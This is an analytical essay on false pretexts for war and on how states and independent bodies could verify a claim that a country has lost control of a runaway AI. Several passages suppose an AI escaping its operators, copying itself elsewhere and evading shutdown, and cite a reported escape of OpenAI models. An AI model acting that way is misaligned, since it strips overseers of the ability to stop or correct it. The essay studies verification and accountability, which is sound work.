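In August 2008 Russia used a real emergency as cover for wider aims. Georgian forces had shelled Tskhinvali, the capital of the breakaway region of South Ossetia, where Russian peacekeepers were stationed. Russia invaded, saying it was protecting its peacekeepers and citizens from a genocide that it said had killed as many as 2,000 people.

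An inquiry for the European Union reported a year later that the Georgian shelling was unlawful and that Russia could defend its peacekeepers if Georgia had attacked them. But it found that much of Russia's campaign went far beyond defence, and found no evidence of genocide. Russian investigators had by then counted 162 civilian deaths in South Ossetia. Russia had recognised South Ossetia and another Georgian region, Abkhazia, as independent states less than three weeks after the shelling.

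Selfish motives alone do not show that a danger is false. *Humanitarian Intervention and Disinterestedness* (2007) assumes that no state is ever wholly disinterested, and describes a test that accepts selfish motives if the humanitarian aim remains the main one. Motives are hard to rank from outside, so it is easier to compare what a state does with the danger it names. Russia, for example, recognised two new countries, which it did not need to do to defend a barracks.

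In February 2022 President Putin said he was invading Ukraine to protect people in the eastern Donbas region, who he claimed had faced genocide for eight years. UN monitors had recorded 25 civilian deaths from the conflict there in 2021. In March the International Court of Justice said it had seen no evidence to support the genocide accusation and ordered Russia to suspend its military operations.

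Some of Russia's preparations were exposed within hours. On 18 February the leaders of the two Russian-backed regions released videos announcing an emergency evacuation, and journalists found from the files' metadata that the videos had been recorded two days earlier. The American government had also warned publicly that Russia might stage an attack to justify an invasion. Russia still invaded, but the exposure left it with little chance of persuading other governments.

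### The American operation in Venezuela

On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed targets around Caracas, seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, and flew them to New York to face drug charges. Venezuelan officials said at least 80 people died. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, called the raid a "surgical law enforcement operation", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He told the Security Council that Maduro was not a legitimate head of state, and he cited the American capture of Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, in 1989 (United Nations).

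Most lawyers reject these arguments. Chatham House's *The US capture of President Nicolás Maduro* (2026) finds neither a Security Council mandate nor any Venezuelan armed attack. Schmitt and two colleagues reach the same conclusion in Just Security's *International Law and the U.S. Military and Law Enforcement Operations in Venezuela*. They argue that drug trafficking is too remote from the deaths it leads to to count as an armed attack, because independent dealers sell the drugs to willing buyers. An arrest in another state also requires that state's consent. When Israeli agents abducted the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentina in 1960, the Security Council asked Israel to make reparation. The Panama precedent gives Waltz little support, because the UN General Assembly condemned that operation as a flagrant violation of international law.

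The opposing case rests on consent. Kontorovich (2026), in *Was Trump's Maduro Operation Illegal?*, notes that the United States already recognised Edmundo González as the winner of Venezuela's 2024 election. González responded to the raid by telling Venezuelans to prepare for reconstruction, which Kontorovich thinks could count as consent. He argues that each state must decide for itself who governs another country, but concedes that this leaves room for abuse, as when Russia relied on Yanukovych's letter in Crimea. The critics have the better argument, because González did not control the country and welcoming the raid afterwards does not show that he authorised it beforehand.

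The factual case for the operation was also weaker than officials had claimed. Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers* examines a memo dated 23 December 2025, in which Justice Department lawyers wrote that intelligence agencies had "difficulty corroborating reports that Maduro personally directs this activity", meaning the drug trade. Military commanders had not advised the lawyers that Maduro's actions were a direct or imminent threat to American forces. KEYT reported that the lawyers reached no definitive conclusion on international law. The public saw a redacted version of the memo on 13 January, ten days after the raid.

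Prosecutors also retreated from a central accusation, that Maduro led an organised drug cartel called the Cartel de los Soles. They named the cartel 32 times in their 2020 indictment but only twice in the new one, unsealed on the day of his capture (The Deep Dive's *Justice Department Quietly Drops Drug Cartel Claim That Justified Venezuela Operation*). They still charge him with trafficking. President Trump said the United States would "run" Venezuela, and demanded the return of oil assets he called stolen. The administration had exaggerated a real crime into an attack on America while openly pursuing other aims.

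At the Security Council, Colombia, Russia, Eritrea and Uganda called the operation aggression. Venezuela's representative objected that no state may be "judge, party and executor of the world order", according to the United Nations' *Threats to international peace and security* (2026). Nobody proposed a resolution because, according to the Center for International Policy, the United States was certain to veto it.

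### Why refutation came too late

In most of these cases, the accuser held the evidence. Japanese soldiers controlled the railway at Mukden, and the NSA kept its intercepts on Tonkin secret for four decades. The accuser could also choose when to act. Japan and Germany attacked within hours of the incidents they had staged, and the invasion of Iraq cut short inspections that needed months to complete.

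The accused often had little credibility. Iraq had lied to inspectors before, so its truthful denials in 2003 convinced few people in Washington or London. According to PBS (2004), Duelfer said that American analysts had lacked "ground truth" because they had so few sources in the country, and that Saddam had wanted the world to think he was better armed than he was. Showing that something does not exist also takes longer than alleging that it does.

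### Whether a claim about AI would be harder to check

Several of these problems would be worse if the accusation concerned a runaway AI. A government that had learned of the escape by hacking the developer would be reluctant to publish its proof, because the accused state could then discover how the hackers got in and shut them out. The evidence would consist mostly of computer logs, which a skilled forger can write or alter. Inspectors who find traces of enriched uranium can send samples to several laboratories, but a log entry has no physical properties to test. Its credibility depends on who has held the file and whether independent records match it.

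Few people could judge evidence that a state has lost control of its AI, and many of them work for AI developers or for governments with an interest in the answer. Diplomats at the Security Council could understand Blix when he said he had found no underground factory, but they would have more trouble with two teams of engineers who disagreed about whether a program was following an instruction or evading one.

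Time pressure would also favour the accuser. Blix could reasonably ask for months to complete his inspections because weapons factories are slow to build. A government that says an AI will copy itself within the hour can reject any investigation as too slow. In a real emergency it would be right, but a dishonest government could use the same argument.

Rivals also have a strong motive to make the accusation. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to consider sabotaging a competitor that is close to superintelligence. A government losing that race would gain from destroying the leader's data centre even if the AI inside was fully under control, and calling the strike a rescue would make it easier to justify. It might only need to exaggerate a real incident. For example, a hostile government could have described the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 as proof that the United States had lost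 control of its AI. Exaggeration is more likely than forgery because anyone who checked the story would find that part of it was true.

The truth might not come out afterwards either, as it did in Iraq, because the bombing could destroy the logs.

Claims of harm already under way are easier to check than predictions of harm. If an AI is attacking hospitals in several countries, each hospital has its own records, and so do the internet companies that carried the traffic. A forger would have to make all of these records agree. Other governments should therefore give much more weight to matching records from independent victims than to one state's secret assessment of what an AI might do. Even matching records may not show whether a runaway AI is responsible, since human hackers can imitate one. A host state could also exploit that doubt by attacking deliberately and then claiming that its AI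 had escaped.

### When the host's denial is false

The opposite danger is that a host government has lost control and denies it. In April 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and in 1988 they presented that explanation in the United States, where some scientists found it plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

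A government that had lost control of an AI would have similar reasons to lie. An admission could crash its stock market, expose it to claims for compensation, and lead foreigners to demand inspections of its most valuable technology. It might also fear that an admission would give another state an excuse to attack. A government may also issue a false denial in good faith because the developer has not told it about the problem. If an Australian minister had asked American officials about the Medicare breach in August, before OpenAI had disclosed it, the officials might have given an honest but mistaken answer.

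A state's denial that it has lost control of its AI proves little either way. What it lets others examine, such as network records or a supervised shutdown of the suspect system, is more useful evidence. Refusal should increase suspicion, but it is not proof. Iraq obstructed inspectors for years after destroying its chemical weapons, and foreign governments wrongly took the obstruction as a sign that it still had them.

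False alarms also make true warnings harder to believe. In early 2022 several European governments doubted American intelligence that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, partly because they remembered the false claims about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war. If a state exaggerated a minor AI escape, the next state to suffer a serious one could find it harder to get help.

### Whether a new exception would invite abuse

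The main argument against adding an exception to the ban on force is that states would abuse it. The argument is centuries old. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, allowed war on behalf of another ruler's oppressed subjects and said that a right does not disappear because evil men abuse it. Emer de Vattel replied in 1758 that this gave ambition "numberless pretexts". In the twentieth century Ian Brownlie called a right of humanitarian intervention "a general license to vigilantes and opportunists". Most governments agree with him. *Humanitarian Intervention and Pretexts for War* (Goodman, 2006), which collects these objections and argues against them, reports that more than 133 states rejected such a right in the years around 2000.

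Goodman, a Harvard law professor at the time, thought that legalising humanitarian intervention might discourage wars fought for other reasons. States that want a war already find justifications, so one more would make little difference. But officials and voters come to expect a policy that fits the justification a leader chooses, and leaders may start to believe their own rhetoric. A government that presents its quarrel as a humanitarian rescue may then find it harder to fight for territory.

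Goodman supports this with studies of armed disputes since 1816. When two major powers clashed over territory, the probability of war was 42 per cent. When they clashed over a country's government, the category closest to humanitarian intervention, it was under 6 per cent. If a recognised right to intervene led states to frame more quarrels as disputes over government, fewer might end in war. Goodman admits that his inferences are speculative, because the studies were not designed to test pretexts.

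The abuse argument fits AI better, at least for the use of force. Goodman's mechanism takes time, because voters and officials have to hold leaders to what they have said as a dispute develops. A strike on a data centre might be over before anyone outside the government had seen the evidence. A claim that a foreign AI threatens the nation is also much closer to the case made for invading Iraq than to a humanitarian appeal. The US government won support for that war mainly by warning of weapons and terrorism, and Goodman cites polls in which only small minorities of Americans favoured invading for aims such as saving Iraq's people. Leaders who had frightened their own public might find it harder to accept a compromise.

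His argument is stronger for measures that take longer, such as sanctions or a mission the Security Council has authorised. A government that publicly says it only wants one system switched off can expect others to question that aim if its engineers are still in the host state's networks a month later, or if they leave with the developer's models.

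## Independent bodies that could establish whether control was lost

When one government accuses another of losing control of its AI and the other denies it, neither is a reliable judge of the facts. An attribution body is an independent international body that establishes what happened and who or what caused it. Its findings are factual, and a court or the Security Council would still have to decide whether the conduct legally counts as a state's own. No such body exists for AI. The closest models are the investigators who have examined chemical attacks in Syria, nuclear programmes and the destruction of a Malaysian airliner.

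### Chemical weapons in Syria

During Syria's civil war, governments agreed to have someone establish whether chemical attacks had taken place before they agreed to have the attackers named. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, set up a Fact-Finding Mission in April 2014. Its experts interview patients and doctors, examine munitions, and split each sample between laboratories that work independently of each other. The OPCW does not let the mission say who was responsible, which probably made the mission easier for Syria to accept.

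In August 2015 the Security Council created a second body, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, to identify those responsible "to the greatest extent feasible". Its investigators could not safely visit the sites. According to the Mechanism's *Fourth report* (2016), they worked from more than 200 interviews, over 450 videos, satellite images and forensic analysis. They concluded that Syrian helicopters had dropped toxic chemicals in three of nine cases and that Islamic State had fired shells filled with sulfur mustard in a fourth. In the other five, they could not resolve contradictions in the evidence. Syria had told them that no flight plans existed, but later disclosed that a national committee had reviewed some.

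In October 2017 the Mechanism also held Syria responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun (*OPCW – UN Joint Investigative Mechanism*, fact sheet, 2018). Russia, Syria's ally, rejected the Mechanism's findings (Arms Control Association, *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*). On 17 November Russia vetoed a 30-day extension that twelve Council members supported, and the Mechanism's mandate expired at midnight. Russia's ambassador said he could accept an extension only if the Council corrected "fundamental flaws" in the Mechanism's work (United Nations, *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism*, 2017).

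The OPCW's member states then voted 82 to 24 to give the organisation the job of assigning blame. *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) quotes Russia's objection that only the Security Council could legitimately re-establish such a body. Russia could not block the decision because no state has a veto at the OPCW's conference. *Countering the Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria* (Becker-Jakob, 2019) describes the new Investigation and Identification Team as a step in the right direction that had political drawbacks.

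The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team can name people, military units and governments, but it cannot convict anyone or make a final ruling that a state broke the treaty. Its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds", meaning enough reliable information for a prudent person to conclude that something happened, which is less than a criminal court would require. Although the OPCW's *Work of the Investigation and Identification Team* (2019) reminded member states that they are legally bound to cooperate, the team cannot compel them. Syria refused to cooperate until President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024.

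Syria's new government gave the team full access. The *Fifth Report by the OPCW Investigation and Identification Team* (2026) found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people whom the team could name. The team also considered whether someone might have planted the cylinder, and looked for traces of chlorine in its rust and paint. It published the report in January 2026, more than nine years after the attack.

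The consequences for Syria were modest. After the team's first report, the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a decision against Syria in July 2020 by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions (The Trench, *Syria stands formally accused*). Member states suspended Syria's voting rights the next year and restored them in July 2026 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). That spring, the OPCW and the new authorities had found chemical weapons that Assad's government never declared (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, 2026) and that years of inspections had missed.

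An AI investigation that depended on a Security Council mandate could be ended by a veto, as the Joint Investigative Mechanism was, especially if the host state was a permanent member. The OPCW could avoid the veto because an existing treaty provided a conference that could vote, but AI has no equivalent treaty or conference.

### Nuclear inspectors

The IAEA has much better access, because states agree to inspections before anyone accuses them. Its inspectors audit records, count nuclear material, and install cameras and tamper-proof seals. Some equipment sends encrypted data to the agency without an inspector present. Routine inspections are limited to agreed points in declared facilities, and before 1991 they failed to detect Iraq's secret programme. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* describes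 the voluntary 1997 protocol that widened inspectors' access in response. According to the IAEA, inspectors can usually visit other locations under the protocol at 24 hours' notice, and any place on a site they are already inspecting at two hours' notice.

If a state's explanations are inadequate, the agency can seek a special inspection. It demanded one in North Korea in 1993, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state may therefore refuse inspectors even when it has accepted their right of access by treaty.

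The International Atomic Energy Agency tries to give "credible assurance" that states are keeping their commitments or, in the words of its former head Mohamed ElBaradei, to "sound the alarm" (IAEA). Its board can also find a state in breach of its safeguards agreement, as it did with Iran in June 2025.

Inspectors also depend on "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where the material has been. They lost it at the Iranian sites that Israel and the United States bombed. In a letter of February 2026, Iran told the agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (PBS, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*). With software, even a short gap could ruin an investigation. If a data centre's monitoring fails for an hour, the AI may copy itself elsewhere, and counting the machines afterwards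 will not reveal the copy.

### The downing of flight MH17

A missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board investigated the cause without assigning blame and concluded in October 2015 that a Russian-made Buk missile had hit the aircraft. Police and prosecutors from five countries, including Ukraine, ran a separate criminal inquiry and traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade. Russia vetoed an international tribunal, so the case went to a Dutch court, which convicted three men in their absence in 2022.

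*Stateless Attribution*, a RAND Corporation study by Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017), credits the published technical evidence with persuading most observers despite Russia's denials. It adds that Bellingcat, a group of independent researchers, used open sources to make the findings more precise.

The Netherlands and Australia also took Russia to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, in 2022 (Government of the Netherlands, *ICAO Council*, 2025). On 12 May 2025 its Council voted that Russia had failed to uphold its obligations under air law (ICAO, 2025), namely the duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. According to Uniting Aviation's *The ICAO Council vote on the Flight MH17 case*, this was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between states. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice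 in September 2025.

The Council consists of governments, so its decision has more political weight than an investigator's report but is easier to dismiss as political. The decision came almost eleven years after the crash. The Dutch Safety Board took fifteen months, partly because it did not have to decide who was to blame. An AI inquiry could divide the work the same way, with one body announcing which system was doing the damage while others were still investigating whether anyone had ordered it.

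### Why no body attributes cyberattacks

Several groups have proposed an international body to investigate cyberattacks. In 2014 a paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggested a council that would attribute attacks and settle the resulting disputes between states. Microsoft later proposed an organisation modelled on the IAEA.

In a study paid for by Microsoft, Davis and colleagues at RAND proposed a consortium of 20 to 40 experts from technology companies, universities and research organisations, with no government members. They argued that governments often refuse to publish the intelligence behind their accusations, accuse each other for political reasons, and would steer a joint body away from cases that might expose their own hackers. A victim would request an investigation, and the votes of a minority of members would be enough to accept it. The consortium would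 publish its evidence, its level of confidence and any dissenting opinions, but would leave punishment to others.

Nobody has created any of these bodies. A body of states would need an agreement that major powers do not want. By the time RAND wrote its report, the United States and others had said they would not support an arms-control treaty for cyber weapons. China and the United States disagree about public accusations of hacking, as a joint publication by the Carnegie Endowment and a Shanghai institute acknowledges. A consortium without governments would avoid treaty negotiations, but it would have to build its reputation case by case and find funding that did not compromise its independence. Even a trusted finding might change little. The Stimson Center (2025) argues that deterring cyberattacks depends mainly on political resolve, since only governments can impose sanctions or retaliate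 diplomatically.

RAND's model would also fit a runaway AI less well than an ordinary hack. RAND assumed that a victim who asked for help would open its own networks, where much of the evidence would be. When an AI escapes, the developer and the data centre operator hold the most important records, and they may not want an investigation. Some of the companies best qualified to join the consortium also develop AI, so they might have to judge a competitor or themselves.

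### What investigators would have to establish about an AI

The investigators would first need to confirm that the harmful behaviour occurred. The victims' network logs and altered files are usually the best evidence, and internet companies can check them against their own traffic records.

To identify the system that caused the harm, the investigators need records from the companies that ran it. A cloud company can tell them who rented a server, which programs used its chips and when. The developer's logs should contain the instructions the AI received, the commands it issued and the text it produced. These would help the investigators distinguish a runaway AI from a human hacker using a stolen copy.

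If investigators can capture a server's memory while the AI is running, they may also recover its weights. They could then compare a digital fingerprint of those weights with one from the developer's own copy. A match would be strong evidence that the two models are the same, but a mismatch would prove little because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Investigators would then have to compare the weights directly, which would require the developer to show outsiders its most valuable secret.

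The central question is whether the operators can still stop the AI. Chemical and nuclear inspectors have never had to answer a question quite like this. The most direct evidence would come from a supervised shutdown test. Investigators would copy the logs, and then the operators would cancel the AI's passwords and end its processes while outside engineers watched the site's network traffic and electricity use. If all activity stopped and did not resume for several days, the operators would probably have control of the copies they knew about, but the test can't detect a copy that nobody has found. The host might reasonably object to testing machines that keep a hospital running, so investigators could begin with less important ones.

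A failed test is also ambiguous, because a government that had secretly ordered the attack could tell the operators to fail on purpose. The investigators should therefore choose some of the commands themselves and check that the operators carried them out.

Finding a concealed order is the hardest task. Useful evidence would include the AI's instructions, payments for its computers, and the time at which the operators first tried to stop it. Engineers who were on duty could say what they saw and who telephoned them, but only if they could speak without their managers or government officials in the room. In Syria, the Joint Investigative Mechanism traced helicopters to two airbases but could not confirm who commanded the squadrons. Investigators of an AI incident might likewise identify the system and still not know whether a minister had approved its actions. If they found no order, they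 should report only that they found none, since an official can give an order in person and leave no record.

Much of this evidence could disappear before an investigation began. Companies routinely delete old logs, and OpenAI waited weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. An attribution body would need the power to order companies to preserve their records as soon as it received a credible report, before deciding whether to investigate.

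### What the UN panel and national institutes may do today

The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, but nothing in the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) lets the panel enter a data centre, demand records or investigate a particular incident. The resolution provides for 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research. They produce one summary report a year, with shorter briefs as needed, and the reports may not prescribe policy. The panel covers only non-military AI, so an escaped military system would be outside its remit.

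The United Nations nonetheless calls the panel "an early-warning system and evidence engine". That description is fair if it means warning governments about general trends, such as models getting better at evading their operators, but it would be misleading in a crisis because the panel has no means of learning that a specific AI has escaped. The panel could still help to find qualified investigators. Its members must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms during a review at its eighty-second session, which begins in September 2027.

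National institutes have more technical experience. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced models, mostly by agreement with the developers. Both belong to government departments, and neither was set up as a regulator with powers to search a company. The European Commission has stronger powers under the European Union's AI Act. It can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, request access to the models and fine companies that refuse.

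None of these bodies may inspect a foreign data centre without the host state's consent. A British or American team could do useful work if invited. But China would have little reason to trust an American government laboratory's finding that a Chinese company had lost control of its AI, and the United States would be just as suspicious of a Chinese government laboratory's finding about an American company. This problem led Davis and colleagues to exclude governments from their consortium.

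### How much one alarm proves

Even an honest and competent body will sometimes raise a false alarm. Suppose it examines 1,000 suspicious incidents and control has been lost in 2 per cent of them. Suppose it also detects 90 per cent of the real cases and wrongly raises an alarm in 10 per cent of the others. These rates are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 incidents are real cases of lost control. The body detects 18 of them but also raises false alarms for 98 of the other 980 incidents. Only 18 of its 116 alarms are correct, so the chance that any one alarm is real is about 15.5 per cent. Most of the alarms are false, even though the body judges 90 per cent of incidents correctly, because real cases are so rare.

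Now suppose that a second body, equally accurate and fully independent, examines those 116 incidents. On average it will confirm 16.2 of the 18 real cases and repeat 9.8 of the 98 false alarms. The chance that a confirmed alarm is real is therefore 16.2/26, or about 62 per cent. The same result follows from the odds. Each alarm is nine times as likely in a real case as in a false one (90 per cent against 10), so it multiplies the odds by nine:

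2 : 98 → 18 : 98 → 162 : 98

A third independent alarm would raise the probability to about 94 per cent. If the second body found nothing wrong, the probability would fall back to 2 per cent.

These gains depend on the bodies making different mistakes. If both rely on the same forged log, the second will repeat every false alarm that the forgery caused, so its agreement adds no evidence and the probability stays at 15.5 per cent. If the second body repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the probability rises only to about 25 per cent. Before the 2003 war, American claims about Iraqi mobile weapons laboratories relied heavily on one informant, known as Curveball, who was lying, and agencies that repeated his story added no independent evidence for it.

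Splitting a chemical sample between two laboratories can expose a mistake by one of them, but both will get the same result from a planted sample. That is why the OPCW team also studied the cylinder's rust and paint. Giving two teams the same computer log has the same limitation. A second confirmation of an AI escape should therefore come from a different kind of record, held by someone else. If the first finding is based on the developer's logs, the second could use the electricity company's meter readings or the victims' own files.

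The starting probability matters as much as the test. If hospitals in three countries had already traced attacks to one developer's servers, investigators might reasonably start at 30 per cent instead of 2 per cent. A single alarm would then raise the probability to about 79 per cent.

If governments act only when both bodies raise an alarm, they will miss about 19 per cent of real cases, compared with 10 per cent if they act on the first, and they will lose time while the AI may be spreading. An attribution body could reduce the delay by publishing a provisional finding within hours, stating how confident it was and which sources it had used, and correcting the finding as more evidence arrived. An early finding might give a hostile government a pretext to attack, but that government would have to explain why it had acted on a warning that the investigators themselves considered uncertain.

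How much certainty a government needs depends on what it plans to do. A 15 per cent chance of a real escape is enough to justify preserving logs, warning hospitals and asking the host to admit inspectors, because these steps do little harm if the alarm is false. That probability is far too low to justify an air strike. Even if governments struck only after two independent alarms, more than one strike in three would hit a state that had not lost control. While the affected state waits for better evidence, it can block the suspect traffic and disconnect its own hospitals from the internet.

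## When an unlawful intervention could still be legitimate, and what states could agree in advance

A government may have strong evidence that a foreign AI is killing its people and still have no lawful way to use force. The host state may refuse consent, a veto may block the Security Council, and few states would accept a claim of self-defence against software. If the government acts anyway, other states have to decide how to respond. They faced a similar decision in 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia without the Council's authorisation.

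### Kosovo and three attitudes to the law

From early 1998 Serbian forces fought Albanian rebels in Kosovo, then a province of Serbia, and killed or expelled many civilians. Peace talks failed in March 1999, and Russia and China opposed any resolution authorising force. NATO then bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days. During the campaign Serbian forces drove more than 800,000 Kosovo Albanians abroad, and Human Rights Watch estimated that the bombing killed about 500 civilians. Yugoslavia gave in that June, and most of the refugees soon went home.

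Sweden's government sponsored an independent commission on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign over Kosovo, led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the Swedish politician Carl Tham. The commission reported in 2000 that the campaign was illegal because the UN Security Council had not approved it, but legitimate because diplomatic options were exhausted and the bombing freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression. It urged states to close the gap between legality and legitimacy.

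Some governments would close the gap between legality and legitimacy by recognizing an exception in the law. Britain claims a right of humanitarian intervention if there is convincing evidence of extreme distress on a large scale, no practicable alternative, and a necessary and proportionate plan. It relied on this claim when it fired missiles at Syria in April 2018. The British test does not require anyone to have committed a crime, so it might cover an AI disaster inside one country that falls outside the responsibility to protect (R2P). But very few states share the British view. Even within NATO, Germany insisted that the alliance's intervention in Kosovo should not become a precedent.

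The American lawyer Thomas Franck preferred to keep the rule and excuse some of those who break it. The title of *What, eat the cabin boy?* (Franck, 2009) comes from an English case of 1884, in which two shipwrecked sailors had killed and eaten a dying boy to stay alive. The court convicted them of murder and sentenced them to death, but the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison. Killing the boy remained a crime, and the punishment reflected the circumstances. In Franck's scheme, other governments decide, like a jury, whether the circumstances excuse an intervention. They hardly objected when Tanzania invaded Uganda in 1979 and overthrew the dictator Idi Amin, but after Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia that same year, the General Assembly called year after year for Vietnam's troops to leave.

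Both invasions removed murderous governments, so the difference in how other governments judged them owed a good deal to Cold War politics and to Vietnam's long occupation. Governments do not judge interventions impartially. The philosopher Thomas Pogge, in *Power v. Truth*, accuses Franck of trying to subvert the Charter's limits on force by having states condone violations of them.

Many governments of the Global South accept neither approach. Khor reported that leaders of the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, met in Havana in April 2000 and rejected the "right" of humanitarian intervention. Global Policy Forum describes a ministerial meeting where one speaker objected to intervention "on the basis of criteria defined by the few". Weak states cannot bomb strong ones, so only strong states could take advantage of a flexible rule. This objection is strong for AI as well. The United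 States and China are the most likely hosts of a runaway system, but nobody would lightly attack either. In practice, the countries exposed by an exception would be smaller ones that rent land and power to foreign companies' data centres.

Franck's approach suits a runaway AI better than a new right to intervene would. It gives no government a legal claim to cite as a pretext, and it leaves the intervener with the risk of being wrong. Because the approach also depends on facts that come out afterwards, a government that hopes for leniency should save the logs and a sealed copy of the AI for investigators. This is a further reason to prefer a remote shutdown to a bomb, which could destroy that evidence.

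### The moral tests when the host denies the problem

The Strategist's *When may states use force?* describes five criteria that have become common in debates about the morality of force, although neither the UN nor anyone else has formally endorsed them. They come from the 2001 commission that proposed the responsibility to protect (R2P), which also asked who had authorised the intervention. In the third variant of the case, the host state denies that it has lost control and refuses help while the harm crosses its border.

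Just cause requires grave harm that is happening or about to happen. Power cuts that kill patients in a neighbouring country would qualify, but the theft of Medicare's files would not. Right intention should depend on what the intervener plans to do with the AI. Taking a copy for the government's own laboratories is much harder to justify than handing it to investigators.

Force is a last resort only if the affected state has tried the peaceful steps that self-defence also requires and has gone to the Security Council. If people are dying by the hour, it can do all of this at the same time. The means must also be proportionate to the harm, including harm to the host state's people, who may not know that an AI has escaped.

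The intervention also needs a reasonable prospect of success. An air strike will often fail this test, because surviving copies can continue the attack.

Proper authority is the most disputed condition. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argue that the Council is a legitimate body but not the only one that could ever authorise force. They reason that an institution cannot demand that nobody build a better one if it repeatedly fails at one of its main tasks, obstructs others who would do it and resists reform. They have in mind Rwanda, where the Council let a genocide proceed. The Council has no such record on AI, so a state that bypassed it in the first AI crisis could not rely on the whole argument. That state would at least need support from governments that have no quarrel with the host.

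A remote shutdown that left the host's hospitals running could pass all six tests. It would be much harder to justify an air strike.

### Whether a danger to everyone changes the balance

Some writers fear that a runaway AI could kill everyone. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if any cause can justify limited military action, or even war, "saving the human race ought to qualify".

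If the AI threatens everyone, part of the moral argument changes. An intervener normally imposes burdens on strangers to protect its own people, but here the host's people would also stand to gain. National borders would do little to contain the danger. James Steinberg, a former American official, made a similar point about another unintended harm when he wanted to keep preventive force available to "stop the spread of deadly disease" (Steinberg (2005), in *Preventive war a useful tool*).

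The trouble is that very large stakes can seem to justify an attack on almost no evidence. Suppose a strike would kill 100 people, and compare that with the expected number of lives saved, which is the fall in the probability of extinction multiplied by the world's eight billion people. The strike comes out ahead if it lowers that probability by more than

100 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 80 million.

No intelligence agency can measure a probability that small. If the calculation also counts future generations, the threshold falls further still.

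But the strike could itself cause a catastrophe. If bombing a nuclear-armed host adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a war that kills a billion people, the expected death toll rises from 100 to 100,100. The strike would then have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 80,000, a threshold a thousand times higher. Because one guess about escalation can change the threshold this much, and the reduction in extinction risk is also a guess, the arithmetic cannot settle whether to strike. The strike might not reduce the risk at all if copies of the AI are already running elsewhere.

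Philosophers had this argument about preventive war after the invasion of Iraq. Banta (2018), in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, explains that Michael Doyle would let a very large expected harm partly make up for a low likelihood. David Luban replied that a general rule allowing states to attack distant threats "would license too many wars". Luban's reply is especially strong for AI, because many governments could each claim that a foreign data centre poses a small chance of disaster. Even if one strike on a data centre were justified, a rule permitting all such strikes might be more dangerous than the AI systems.

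A government need not be nearly certain before it acts. If engineers had good evidence of a 5 per cent chance that one identified system would kill everyone, extreme measures could be justified. But the estimate must rest on observations of that system. General surveys, in which many AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or so, are a reason to regulate the technology, but they are not evidence that a particular system is dangerous. High stakes justify early inspections and warnings even when the evidence is poor, but they can justify a more damaging response only once it is good.

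Legitimacy also depends on whom the attack would hurt. Buchanan defends preventive war against those who are "wrongfully imposing a dire risk". The philosopher Steven Lee objects, in *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), that the target must be morally liable to attack, which is hard to show before it has done any wrong. Ministers who knowingly hide a runaway AI may be imposing such a risk, but the technicians on duty and the patients who depend on the AI's power supply are not.

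### Holding interveners to account

Buchanan and Keohane proposed rules for preventive force in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). A state that wanted to attack would first sign a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to let an impartial body investigate after the fighting. That body would judge whether the state had told the truth and used proportionate force. States that had opposed the action would face the same review, since blocking a justified intervention can also lead to deaths.

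The penalties are the most original part of the scheme. An intervener that turned out to be wrong might owe compensation, and the contract could require it to place assets in escrow beforehand so that even a powerful state could not refuse to pay. The United States and Iran used escrow to settle the hostage crisis in 1981. If the investigators found that the intervener had been right, its opponents might have to help pay for reconstruction. The Council could agree in advance to treat votes on the investigators and their report as procedural, so that no permanent member could veto them.

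Under Article 51, by contrast, a state reports on its own use of force and faces no set penalty if the report is false.

Critics doubt that the scheme would restrain anyone. Some say that only something close to a world government could enforce the penalties, and others say that nobody can estimate the costs of a war well enough to promise proportionate force. Banta imagines the 2003 invasion of Iraq under these rules and concludes that they do too little about the harm that follows a war, partly because people whose country has been attacked over a future threat will resent the occupiers. That criticism applies less to an operation in which forces shut down one computer system and leave.

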